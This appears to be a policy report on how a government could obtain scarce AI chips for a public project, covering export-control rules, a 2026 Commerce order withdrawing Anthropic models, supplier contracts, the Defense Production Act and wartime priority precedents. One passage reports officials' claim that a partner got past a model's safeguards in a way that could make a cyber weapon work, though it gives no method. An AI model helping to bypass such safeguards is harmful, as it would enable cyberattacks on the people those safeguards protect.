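The additions were part of a broader rule on remote access. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips had been renting them in other countries. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that they needed licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could still use chips that belonged to someone else.

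Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant at a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work through a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites. The rule also applies if an operator that bought chips for permitted uses later rents too many of them to such customers.

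This could free chips much sooner than a refused shipment could. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company. Operators that already provide such services must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. If this operator can't get one, it must cut the Chinese company's use to about 760 chips or end the contract. The chips it takes back are already installed and powered, so another customer could start using them almost immediately.

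Again, the operator would probably rent the freed capacity to whoever paid most. A lab might rent the machines for ordinary user traffic. A public project could rent them too, but it might not want to run secret work in a foreign commercial data centre. Commerce could try to make the operator's licence conditional on offering any freed capacity to the project first. The operator might accept if its Chinese customers were valuable enough, but it could also drop them and choose their replacement itself.

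The rule's origin shows that the agency that issues export licences doesn't have sole control over export policy. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If the White House wanted licence conditions that favoured a public project, it could evidently have them drafted outside BIS.

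### The order to Anthropic

Until June 2026, the United States had applied its AI export controls almost entirely to chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

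Officials said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Commerce then lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of organisations (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). It relaxed the controls further on 30 June, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

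The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

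The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code.

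Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call access to Fable a release of technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to the source code. Commerce also cited a provision about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, which fits poorly with an order covering all foreigners.

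Rozenshtein (2026) is less dismissive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He finds the legal framework plausible and suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But he also doubts that remote use is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

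On 23 June an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers challenged the order in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Commerce relaxed the controls a week later.

A GPU that leaves the country is plainly an export, so Commerce would have a stronger legal basis for a letter requiring Nvidia to get a licence for every foreign sale of Rubins than it had for its order to Anthropic. It could then approve buyers one by one, as it did with Mythos. But a delivery to a data centre in Texas isn't an export, so Commerce couldn't use a similar letter to take OpenAI's domestic deliveries and give them to a public project. The order to Anthropic affected Americans only because the company couldn't separate them from its other users, whereas Nvidia can usually tell an order for Texas from one for Abu Dhabi.

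It could still put pressure on the lab. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order to Anthropic made an officially voluntary scheme for reviewing new models compulsory in practice, even though the president's executive order of 2 June had said it did not require licences. The timing supports this, but OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed without the order.

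The scheme's terms are still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If a lab doesn't know the rules, it can't easily judge what it may refuse.

The government could use the same pressure to get chips. Officials might ask a lab to give up some of its delivery slots to a public project, and the lab would know that Commerce could stop its foreign sales the same day. Even if the lab expected to win in court, it might lose weeks of revenue first. No such request is publicly known. If one succeeded, it would leave no rated order, and outsiders might think the lab had simply decided to delay its next model.

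## Buying a place in the queue from Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

A government can also get chips the way Amazon does, by signing a contract early and committing a lot of money. Contracts bind suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, where American priority ratings have no force. But other buyers have already used such contracts to claim most of the 2027 output.

### What buyers promise

Suppose the federal project wants its 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, at about $11 billion, without using a rating. It could make a volume commitment to buy 25,000 GPUs each quarter of 2027. Nvidia might also want a take-or-pay clause, under which the project would pay for all 25,000 even if it had power for only 15,000. If the project prepaid, Nvidia would have some of the money before it had to pay for memory and wafers.

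Nvidia's customers prepay relatively little despite the shortage. They advanced $15.6 billion in the six months to late July 2026, while Nvidia's revenue in the last three of those months alone was $96.2 billion. Most customers pay soon after delivery, and some with investment-grade credit get between 90 days and a year to pay. At the end of July, Nvidia held about $2.8 billion in short-term advances. A project that prepaid its whole order would hand over about four times that amount.

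Nvidia also supports its customers financially. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia has also committed $36 billion to renting computing time from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. Those companies can sell the time to someone else at a better price, so Nvidia is mainly insuring them against a lack of customers.

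Nvidia makes much larger promises to its own suppliers. Its supply commitments were about $50 billion in October 2025 and, according to Shilov, $390 billion by November 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production costs, though Nvidia will use it up sooner as it grows.

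Of the $279 billion Nvidia had committed by July 2026, $179 billion falls due by January 2028 and another $88 billion in the year after that. Some of this is not take-or-pay, because Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, although changes may cost it money. A state that wanted its own memory or packaging could therefore look for capacity Nvidia was willing to release, but Nvidia has little reason to release any while demand exceeds supply.

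Nvidia pays for some capacity before it is built. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes agreements with six suppliers that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production, with new supply arriving from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia says its packaging agreements with Amkor, in Arizona and South Korea, total nearly $3 billion and include prepayments. It is also putting several billion dollars into SPIL's plants in Taiwan, for packaging capacity that SPIL will dedicate to Nvidia by mid-2029.

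### What a state can offer, and what gets in its way

A state's ability to borrow cheaply matters less to Nvidia than to a small supplier. In June 2026 Nvidia borrowed for ten years at about 5%. If the US government could borrow at one percentage point less, it could raise $11 billion for an order two years early and pay roughly $220 million less in interest than Nvidia would. The government and Nvidia would then have a saving of only 2% of the order to share. A packaging company with weaker credit would gain much more from the same early payment.

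Suppliers may care more about what happens if the AI boom ends. Amazon and OpenAI would probably cut their orders at the same time, leaving new plants half empty. A defence or science programme doesn't depend on selling AI services, so it could keep buying. It could also sign a ten-year contract, which is longer than most companies can forecast their need for a particular kind of chip.

The government may also have land and power to offer. Sites often take two or three years to prepare, so a chip company might value a site at a national laboratory with spare electricity more than a slightly higher price. The US Energy Department has used its sites in this way.

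American budget law weakens these advantages. Officials generally can't commit money before Congress appropriates it, and stopgap budgets usually bar them from starting new programmes. The Pentagon needs specific permission from Congress for a multi-year contract worth $500 million or more. For commercial products, federal law lets the government pay no more than 15% of the price before work begins, which would be about $1.7 billion of the $11 billion order.

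Standard federal contracts also let the government cancel for its own convenience. It then pays for work already done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the cancelled work. This is almost the opposite of take-or-pay, so Nvidia would want a large cancellation fee, and the agency might have to set money aside for it from the start. Without such a fee, a promise to keep buying through a slump would depend on Congress funding the purchases each year.

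### Nvidia, TSMC or a cloud company

A government can buy finished GPUs, have its own chip made or rent someone else's machines. Epoch AI's estimates and the companies' own schedules suggest these waits:

| Route | Time to first delivery | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buy standard GPUs from Nvidia | About 6 months for a modest order; about 2 years if it needs a fab upgrade | Customers who ordered earlier |
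| Design a chip and book TSMC | About 2.5 years on an existing process; over 5 with a new one | Design, then wafers, memory and packaging |
| Rent from a cloud company | Almost none for a few thousand GPUs; possibly years for 100,000 | Existing tenants' contracts |

The project's order may now be small for Nvidia. Its 25,000 GPUs a quarter would cost about $2.9 billion. In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), and it took in nearly $8 billion more. The order could fit within that difference, though companies often forecast cautiously and customers were already waiting for the extra output.

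Designing its own chip would take a state longer than buying from Nvidia, but it would avoid Nvidia's profit margin. At its current margin, Nvidia spends about $2.9 billion to fill an $11 billion order. A state with its own design might pay closer to $2.9 billion for manufacturing, plus the cost of design and software. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom said in October 2025 that they had been working on a chip for 18 months and planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026. A government that started now on a similar schedule would get its first chips in mid-2029.

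Renting is quickest if the owner has machines it can release, as SpaceX did for Anthropic. But the tenant depends on the owner for security and keeps no machines when the lease ends. A government that needs secret work done on the site may find few data centres it can use.

### What governments have bought so far

The US Energy Department has done the most to obtain chips by offering sites in exchange. In October 2025 it announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and start up in the first half of 2026, and Solstice would have 100,000. The department described the arrangement as a public-private partnership that included the cloud company Oracle.

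The Department of Energy announced a similar $1 billion partnership with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, for two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The companies planned to install Lux in early 2026 and deliver Discovery in 2028. Reuters reported that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both would share the computing time. This gets machines to the laboratory sooner than an annual budget might, but the government controls only part of their computing time. A half share of a 100,000-GPU machine, for example, is worth no more to the project than 50,000 GPUs, and less if the project needs the whole machine for one training run.

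Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has ordered newer equipment. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two supercomputers there, Mission and Vision, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. The laboratory can therefore get Nvidia's newest generation through an ordinary supplier.

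The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025, is meant to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts its initial funding at $5 billion. Even if the department spent all of that on Vera Rubin systems, it would get about 44,000 GPUs, or around half a percent of expected AI server sales in 2027. The smaller of the two historical budgets, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would be more than 20 times as large as the $5 billion.

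The European Union has announced a larger but less firm plan to buy chips. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, it said it "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, which is about 350,000 GPUs at Vera Rubin prices. The statement names no supplier or delivery dates, so Nvidia couldn't plan production around it as it could around a contract.

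Some of those chips would presumably go to the AI gigafactories, large data centres that the European Commission wants to build with private investors. In February 2025 it proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Five sites of that size would need about $57 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, more than twice the fund. By June 2025 companies and consortia had submitted 76 expressions of interest, with plans for at least 3 million GPUs in total. That is six times what five sites would hold, so it reflects what Europeans would like to build rather than what they have ordered.

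South Korea moved faster with a smaller purchase. Its supplementary budget of May 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, for AI computing. In July the science ministry chose NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud to buy and run 13,136 Nvidia GPUs (10,080 Blackwell B200s and 3,056 older H200s), most of them for public use. The budget works out at about $80,000 per GPU, including servers and other equipment. The ministry planned to bring the machines into service in stages from the end of the year, a wait close to the six months Epoch AI gives for a modest order.

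That October the ministry and Nvidia announced a plan to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs. Up to 50,000 of them, less than a fifth, were for public use, and Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver were to get the rest. Nvidia needs memory from Samsung and SK Group, so it had good commercial reasons to keep the South Korean buyers satisfied. Another country's order might not get the same attention.

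### Purchase commitments under Title III

While Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the US government move an order forward, Title III gives it another way to pay, through loans, subsidies, equipment and purchase commitments. A purchase commitment guarantees a supplier a customer for part of its future output, which can encourage it to build a plant.

Adam Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described the conditions for using Title III to a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). The president must first determine that the item is essential to national defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time without help, and that Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. If total spending under one determination would exceed $50 million, Congress must authorise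 it and its committees must have 30 days' notice. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence.

The $50 million threshold would buy only about 440 Vera Rubin GPUs, or six racks. The waiver could remove the threshold, but the purchase would still need funding. Levin reports that Congress put about $952 million into the Defense Production Act Fund in the ten fiscal years to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion from 2020 to 2025. Together, these sums would pay for less than half of the 100,000-GPU order.

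The fund also can't carry more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one fiscal year to the next. Congress could still appropriate $11 billion for chips if the agency committed nearly all of it by the end of the fiscal year. The cap mainly prevents an agency from saving up over several years for a large order. Like Title I, Title III expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed using both titles to buy GPUs for a government cloud service. Joel Dodge wrote the paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy programme. The proposal's main aim was to reduce the power of the few companies that control cloud computing. The cloud might serve government users first and later open to researchers and the public.

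Under the proposal, the president would declare GPUs essential to national defence, pay for them from the fund and use Title I to get them ahead of other buyers. Dodge argues that GPUs qualify because the armed forces use AI and because the law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems. Title III also allows purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which Dodge reads as a way around ordinary procurement rules. If Dodge is right, Title III might remove some of the limits on prepayment, but it wouldn't provide any funding.

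Dodge expected the fund to buy thousands of H100s, at up to $30,000 each. The full $750 million would have bought at least 25,000 of them, not counting the cost of servers, buildings or electricity. At the price of Vera Rubin systems, it would buy about 6,600 GPUs, which would be useful for university research but far too few for a frontier project. Dodge recommended raising the fund's limits or exempting GPUs from the $50 million threshold, as Congress had partly done for beryllium and radiation-hardened electronics.

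The legal case is weaker for imported chips. Title III is meant to build up "domestic industrial base capabilities", and Levin says its incentives go to businesses that do substantially all of the relevant work in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia. Nvidia designs its GPUs in America, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with mainly Korean memory. Dodge could reply that the cloud would be the domestic capability, and that the law allows purchases for government use. A commitment to buy from Amkor's planned packaging plant in Arizona would fit the law's purpose much better.

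Dodge acknowledges that government purchases of scarce chips could displace important private uses in the near term, and suggests that new factories might ease this problem over time. But buying finished GPUs does little to get those factories built, especially if Nvidia could have sold the same GPUs to someone else.

### Whether owning shares helps

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy just under 10% of the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had been awarded but hadn't yet received. Intel said the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights, and would vote with the board on most matters. The shares entitle the government to part of Intel's profits but don't give it any right to Intel's chips.

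Intel owes the Pentagon chips under a separate programme called Secure Enclave, but that obligation comes from a contract and would remain even if the government sold all its Intel shares. Taiwanese officials likewise didn't use their government's stake in TSMC to claim the car chips they wanted in 2021.

A government can negotiate for both in one deal. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed a market for all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. It also promised a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth product. An AI project could ask a packaging or memory company for a similar agreement, with a right to a fixed share of the output. The project would need that right in writing, because directors have to consider all the shareholders and can't give scarce goods to one just because it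 owns shares.

A stake in Intel might still bring influence, because executives may respond sooner to a large shareholder, particularly one that also grants export licences. But Intel is a minor producer of AI accelerators, so even strong influence over it wouldn't get Nvidia's Rubin GPUs delivered earlier. A supply contract for Intel's American packaging plants could be more useful than its shares.

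### Bidding for chips or paying for factories

If a government outbids Amazon for 25,000 GPUs that Nvidia will make anyway, the government gets them in 2027 instead of Amazon. The extra money mostly goes to Nvidia or compensates Amazon. If the government pays for a new packaging line instead, it may wait until 2028 or 2029 for its chips, but the line can add to total output without affecting Amazon's deliveries.

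A purchase commitment can bring about such an investment for much less than the cost of the plant. Suppose a packaging line costs $1 billion. It will earn $1.4 billion if the boom continues and $400 million if demand collapses, and the company thinks the two are equally likely. Expected earnings are:

0.5 × $1.4 billion + 0.5 × $0.4 billion = $0.9 billion

The company won't build the line because it expects to lose $100 million. If the government promises to buy enough in a slump to raise the company's slump earnings to $800 million, its expected earnings rise to $1.1 billion and the line becomes worth building. The government pays $400 million in a slump and nothing in a boom, so its expected cost is $200 million, less the value of what it receives.

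That promise doesn't put the government ahead of anyone. In a boom the company sells everything to private buyers, and the government gets packaging slots only when few others want them. To have chips during a shortage, the government must also reserve a share of the output, for example by securing the right to buy 20% of the line's capacity at an agreed price. The company would ask for more money, since it would be giving up its most profitable sales.

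Paying for one plant may also add no chips. If memory is the scarcest input, a new packaging line will stand idle until more memory arrives. The government could also end up paying for a line that Nvidia would have financed anyway. Total output would then stay the same, and the reserved share would come out of Nvidia's. Even a plant that does add chips uses chipmaking machines and construction crews that other plants may be waiting for, so it could delay supply to other buyers.

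The delay is a bigger disadvantage in a growing market. If sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an order that takes 1.2% of the capacity sold in 2027 would be about 0.2% of sales in 2029. A government that starts by building factories would have to plan for the much larger machines that labs will have by then.

It could combine the two by trading places with an existing customer. Amazon might give up 25,000 GPUs in 2027 in return for a larger number in 2029 from new factories that the government finances. Amazon would want a lot of extra chips for waiting two years, and it might refuse if it expected those years to decide its position in AI. But the trade would get the project its early chips with Amazon's consent.

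## What happened when governments gave one project first call

Governments have put one project ahead of other buyers several times, mostly in wartime. The projects usually got what they needed, but the harm to everyone else depended on how much the projects took and from whom.

### The Manhattan Project

In July 1942 American officials gave the project to build an atomic bomb a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other wartime construction. Orders rated AAA, AA-1 or AA-2 went ahead of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for urgent programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber. According to the 1947 official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that built the bomb, an ordinary rating also helped to keep the work secret.

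The rating was too low for some of the equipment the project urgently needed. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), poor coordination between the Army and the scientists that summer made it harder to get a higher one. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge, and he secured a higher priority within two days. Groves later recalled that Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, refused at first but agreed when Groves said he would advise the president to abandon the project.

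The project as a whole stayed at a AA-3 priority rating, but on 26 September Groves and his district engineer received formal authority to give AAA to any item that wouldn't otherwise arrive in time, a power no other programme had. One liaison officer in Washington approved each use and reported it to the War Production Board within 24 hours.

The Manhattan District needed the AAA rating early in 1943, when it was negotiating to buy $5 million of equipment from General Electric. About 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating, so an AA-3 order would have waited behind them. The District raised its order to AAA and got the equipment on time.

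The Manhattan District used AAA, the top priority rating, for only a small part of its spending. From October 1942 to March 1946 it issued AAA ratings for a little over $77 million of goods, about 3.5% of the $2.2 billion the project had spent by the end of the war. Much of the $2.2 billion went on wages and buildings, so the AAA share of equipment spending was higher. The District was still the largest user of the rating for at least part of the war. In the five months to February 1945 it accounted for $9 million of the $22 million in AAA orders, compared with $5 million for the rest of the Army.

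When an AAA priority rating wasn't enough, the War Production Board could issue a directive telling a particular factory what to make next. The Manhattan District benefited from these directives more than any other programme in the war, and steel mills and foundries alone received about 1,200 on its behalf. In August 1944 a directive moved about 300 machinists from the main plant of Allis-Chalmers, an engineering company, to a separate works that was behind schedule on equipment for enriching uranium.

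Much of the harm fell on other war programmes. The District reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker, which brought it into conflict with programmes for aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tyre cord. For about a year it also scheduled nearly all the output of Thordarson, a Chicago transformer maker. The official history describes these conflicts but doesn't record how many weeks the other programmes lost. It may also understate the harm, because it is the District's own account.

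The Manhattan District did try to take less from other war production. The magnets for one uranium plant needed more copper than the District could get without disrupting artillery shell production, so it borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. It also bought about 4,000 used machine tools, along with 5,000 new ones. In early 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 tools that manufacturers would have taken four to six months to deliver. The District found them at an aircraft factory that was losing its contracts, and posted an officer there to stop other agencies from taking them first.

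First call also made the project's scientists and contractors less careful. They knew they were working on the country's top project and assumed that somebody would find whatever they asked for. That assumption and the pace of the work led to a stream of last-minute orders that disrupted factories, and the War Production Board complained constantly. A public AI project could develop the same habit, for instance by asking for more GPUs whenever a training run fell behind.

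The District's history concludes that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. This claim is hard to test, but the General Electric order makes it believable. The project was racing to finish before the war ended, and with an AA-3 rating it could have waited a long time for essential equipment.

### How the top rating lost its value

The bomb project needed the AAA rating partly because so many other orders were already rated AA-1. The first American ratings, in 1940, ran from A to C, with ten steps within each letter. As A-rated orders began to compete with one another in some factories, officials added A-1-a, then AA and finally AAA.

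The pressure became much worse after Pearl Harbor. In the first six months of 1942, the armed forces and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, according to *Defensive War*, part of the US government's official history of its wartime administration. That was more than the American economy had produced in its best previous year. Military buyers could rate their own orders, and their contractors could use an A rating to order any material they judged necessary. Nobody kept the total of highly rated orders within the supply.

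Suppose a factory can make 100 valves a month and always fills its top-rated orders first:

| Top-rated orders | Share filled that month | Valves left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90 |
| 80 | 100% | 20 |
| 150 | 67% | 0 |

If a factory makes 100 valves a month and has 10 top-rated orders, it can fill them almost at once with little effect on other buyers. With 80, every top-rated buyer still gets a valve that month, but some may wait until the fourth week. With 150, a third of the top-rated buyers get nothing, and the factory has to choose among them some other way, such as by who ordered first or who complains most. Adding a higher rating helps only until too many buyers have that one too.

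By the spring of 1942 a priority had become only a "hunting license", as *Defensive War* puts it, which let its holder look for materials but did not guarantee them. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, the Navy took aluminium from aircraft makers, and synthetic-rubber plants took valves from the escort ships that protected convoys. That summer production lines closed, usually for short periods, because they lacked a part or material that another programme had taken.

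The same thing happened on a small scale within the bomb project. By the spring of 1944 Thordarson had more than 100 of the project's orders rated AAA, and each of the contractors and officers pressing for delivery said their job mattered most to the war. The company couldn't use the rating to decide which transformer to make first, so the District had to send people to the factory to draw up a single schedule.

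### From a queue to quotas

A better ranking couldn't solve the problem, because the armed forces had ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 the War Production Board found that the year's military programmes totalled about $60 billion, but it estimated that industry could produce only about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10% but still fell far short of the programmes. Under pressure from the Board, the Army cut its own supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November.

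The Board's first attempt at a replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, had each factory report the metals it needed for the next quarter. Officials in Washington then decided how much each factory could buy. The Army and some large manufacturers thought this unworkable, partly because a maker of valves or bearings rarely knew which weapons its products would end up in.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, left those details to the buyers. Every quarter a committee estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among 12 claimants, including the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. Each claimant divided its quota among its main contractors, who then divided their shares among their own suppliers. The plan took full effect in July 1943 and lasted until the end of the war. *Full Tide of War*,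 a later part of the same official history, describes the change as a move from a queue to rationing.

Suppose there are 100 tons of copper, and the Army wants 70, the Navy 50 and everyone else 30. If the Army and Navy both have top ratings, their orders total 120 tons, more than the whole supply, and everyone else gets none. Under quotas, the committee might give the Army 45 tons, the Navy 33 and everyone else 22. The Army then has to decide which of its own orders to drop, because giving them all a higher rating won't get it more copper.

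Each quota also covered only a single quarter, whereas a rating had no end date. A contractor could use a rating to stockpile metal for work that was still far off. Officials found steel in some shipyards that the builders couldn't use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. With quotas, the committee could also match the amounts of different metals so that a programme short of copper didn't receive steel it couldn't use.

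A shipyard could receive its full quota of steel and still lack valves or motors, so the War Production Board also had to control the production schedules for important components.

Ratings and directives continued alongside the quotas, and the bomb project used all three. It always got the metal it asked for, even though its plans changed so often that it needed emergency allotments in some quarters and returned surplus metal in others. The system could handle one such exception, but it couldn't have treated every claimant this way.

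Synthetic rubber was nearly a second exception. Japan had cut off more than 90% of America's natural rubber supply, and in July 1942 Congress passed a bill that would have put materials for a new rubber agency ahead of all other deliveries. President Roosevelt vetoed it because he wanted one body to decide among all the war programmes. In September the War Production Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, appointed a rubber director, who pushed his plants forward aggressively and clashed with the aircraft and escort-ship programmes over parts. But Nelson refused to let him allocate scarce materials other than rubber, even for the rubber plants.

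### Apollo, Minuteman and the first integrated circuits

The next two projects had top ratings but took little from private buyers. President Kennedy gave the Apollo moon programme a DX rating in April 1962, and the Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile already had one. Both needed small, light computers, and their designers chose integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The chips were new, expensive and available only in small numbers.

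Hardly any private customers wanted integrated circuits in 1962. By the economist John Tilton's count, the US government bought essentially all of the $4 million worth that American companies sold that year, at an average price of $50. By 1968, sales had reached $312 million and the average price had fallen to $2.33. The government was spending almost 30 times as much as in 1962, but its share had fallen to 37% because private purchases had grown from almost nothing to nearly $200 million a year.

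The ratings probably contributed little to this growth. They could move an order up the queue, but the manufacturers invested and learned because a customer placed large orders and would pay high prices for reliable parts. Military and space orders paid for the early, costly years of production, and civilian buyers later got cheaper chips.

A public AI project couldn't repeat this with GPUs, because private companies already buy so many that the government would be a small customer. It might be able to with a new kind of chip that private buyers don't yet want, perhaps one with unusual security features. Giving the project priority for such a chip would delay other buyers only if their chips needed the same factory time.

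### Airliners and the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, the US government put military aircraft ahead of airliners, mostly without issuing formal orders. The best record of the effects is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the lawsuit that followed. In 1965 Eastern, one of the largest American airlines, began placing orders with Douglas for nearly 100 jets, for about half a billion dollars in total. Douglas delivered 90 of them late, by an average of about 80 days. The last one arrived in January 1969.

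Airliners and military aircraft had carried the same DO rating since the Korean War. By the end of 1965, urgent military orders were becoming too numerous to upgrade one at a time to the higher DX rating, so the Pentagon asked to remove the airliners' rating. Airlines and manufacturers objected strongly. The Pentagon dropped the request, and in return the manufacturers agreed to build particular military orders first, although both kinds of aircraft kept the same rating.

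The shortages were mostly of parts and skilled workers. Pratt & Whitney, the only supplier of engines for Douglas's jets, sped up work on military engines because it feared its commercial orders would lose their rating. The head of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that Douglas was his most important customer and that serving it first would have been in his company's interest. He put military spare parts ahead anyway because he believed he had no choice.

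The delays damaged Douglas as well as Eastern. Airlines paid for each plane on delivery, so an unfinished plane tied up Douglas's money until the engines and landing gear arrived. In 1966 Douglas forecast a loss of nearly $30 million and ran so short of cash that its creditors insisted it merge with a stronger company, which it did in April 1967, joining McDonnell. A server maker that had bought most of the parts for a customer's racks could face a similar problem if Nvidia sent the GPUs to a public project instead.

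Eastern sued, and in 1973 a jury found that none of the delay was excusable. With interest, the award was about $24.6 million, roughly 5% of the price of the planes. Eastern's expert had estimated the airline's lost profits at $23.4 million, while McDonnell Douglas's expert thought the late deliveries had saved Eastern at least $1.3 million.

The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury to excuse only delays that came from formal government orders. The appeals court held that delays caused by informal government pressure could also be excused, under both the contracts and section 707 of the Defense Production Act, because officials could have issued a binding order against any company that refused.

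The court didn't decide how much of the delay the military had caused. Eastern blamed bad management at Douglas, and there was also evidence of labour shortages. Military priority therefore caused at most 80 days of delay on average, and may have caused much less. The case shows more clearly that suppliers may rearrange their queues after a phone call, leaving customers whose orders are delayed with little written evidence of why.

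### Covid-19 vaccines and an eye drug

In late 2020, there was a shortage of capacity on the production lines that fill vials with vaccines and other injected drugs. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, used the Defense Production Act to give Covid-19 vaccines priority at Catalent, a company that makes and packages drugs for other firms. Catalent then cancelled production slots it had guaranteed for Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, according to a 17 December announcement by the drug's maker, Horizon Therapeutics (2020).

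Tepezza was the only drug with US approval to treat thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Horizon had booked capacity at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*. Supplies began to run out at the end of December. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients on the drug may have gone without it for more than four months.

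Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10% on the day of the announcement, cutting the company's value by about $1.5 billion at the low point. Horizon also lost about three months' sales of the drug, Tepezza. Scrip's *With Return Of Tepezza Supply, Horizon Is Ready To Get Back* cites a later forecast of more than $1.55 billion in Tepezza sales for 2021 despite the missing quarter, or an average of over $500 million in each of the other three. The lasting loss was probably smaller, because sales were growing and some patients only postponed treatment, but it could still have been hundreds of millions of dollars.

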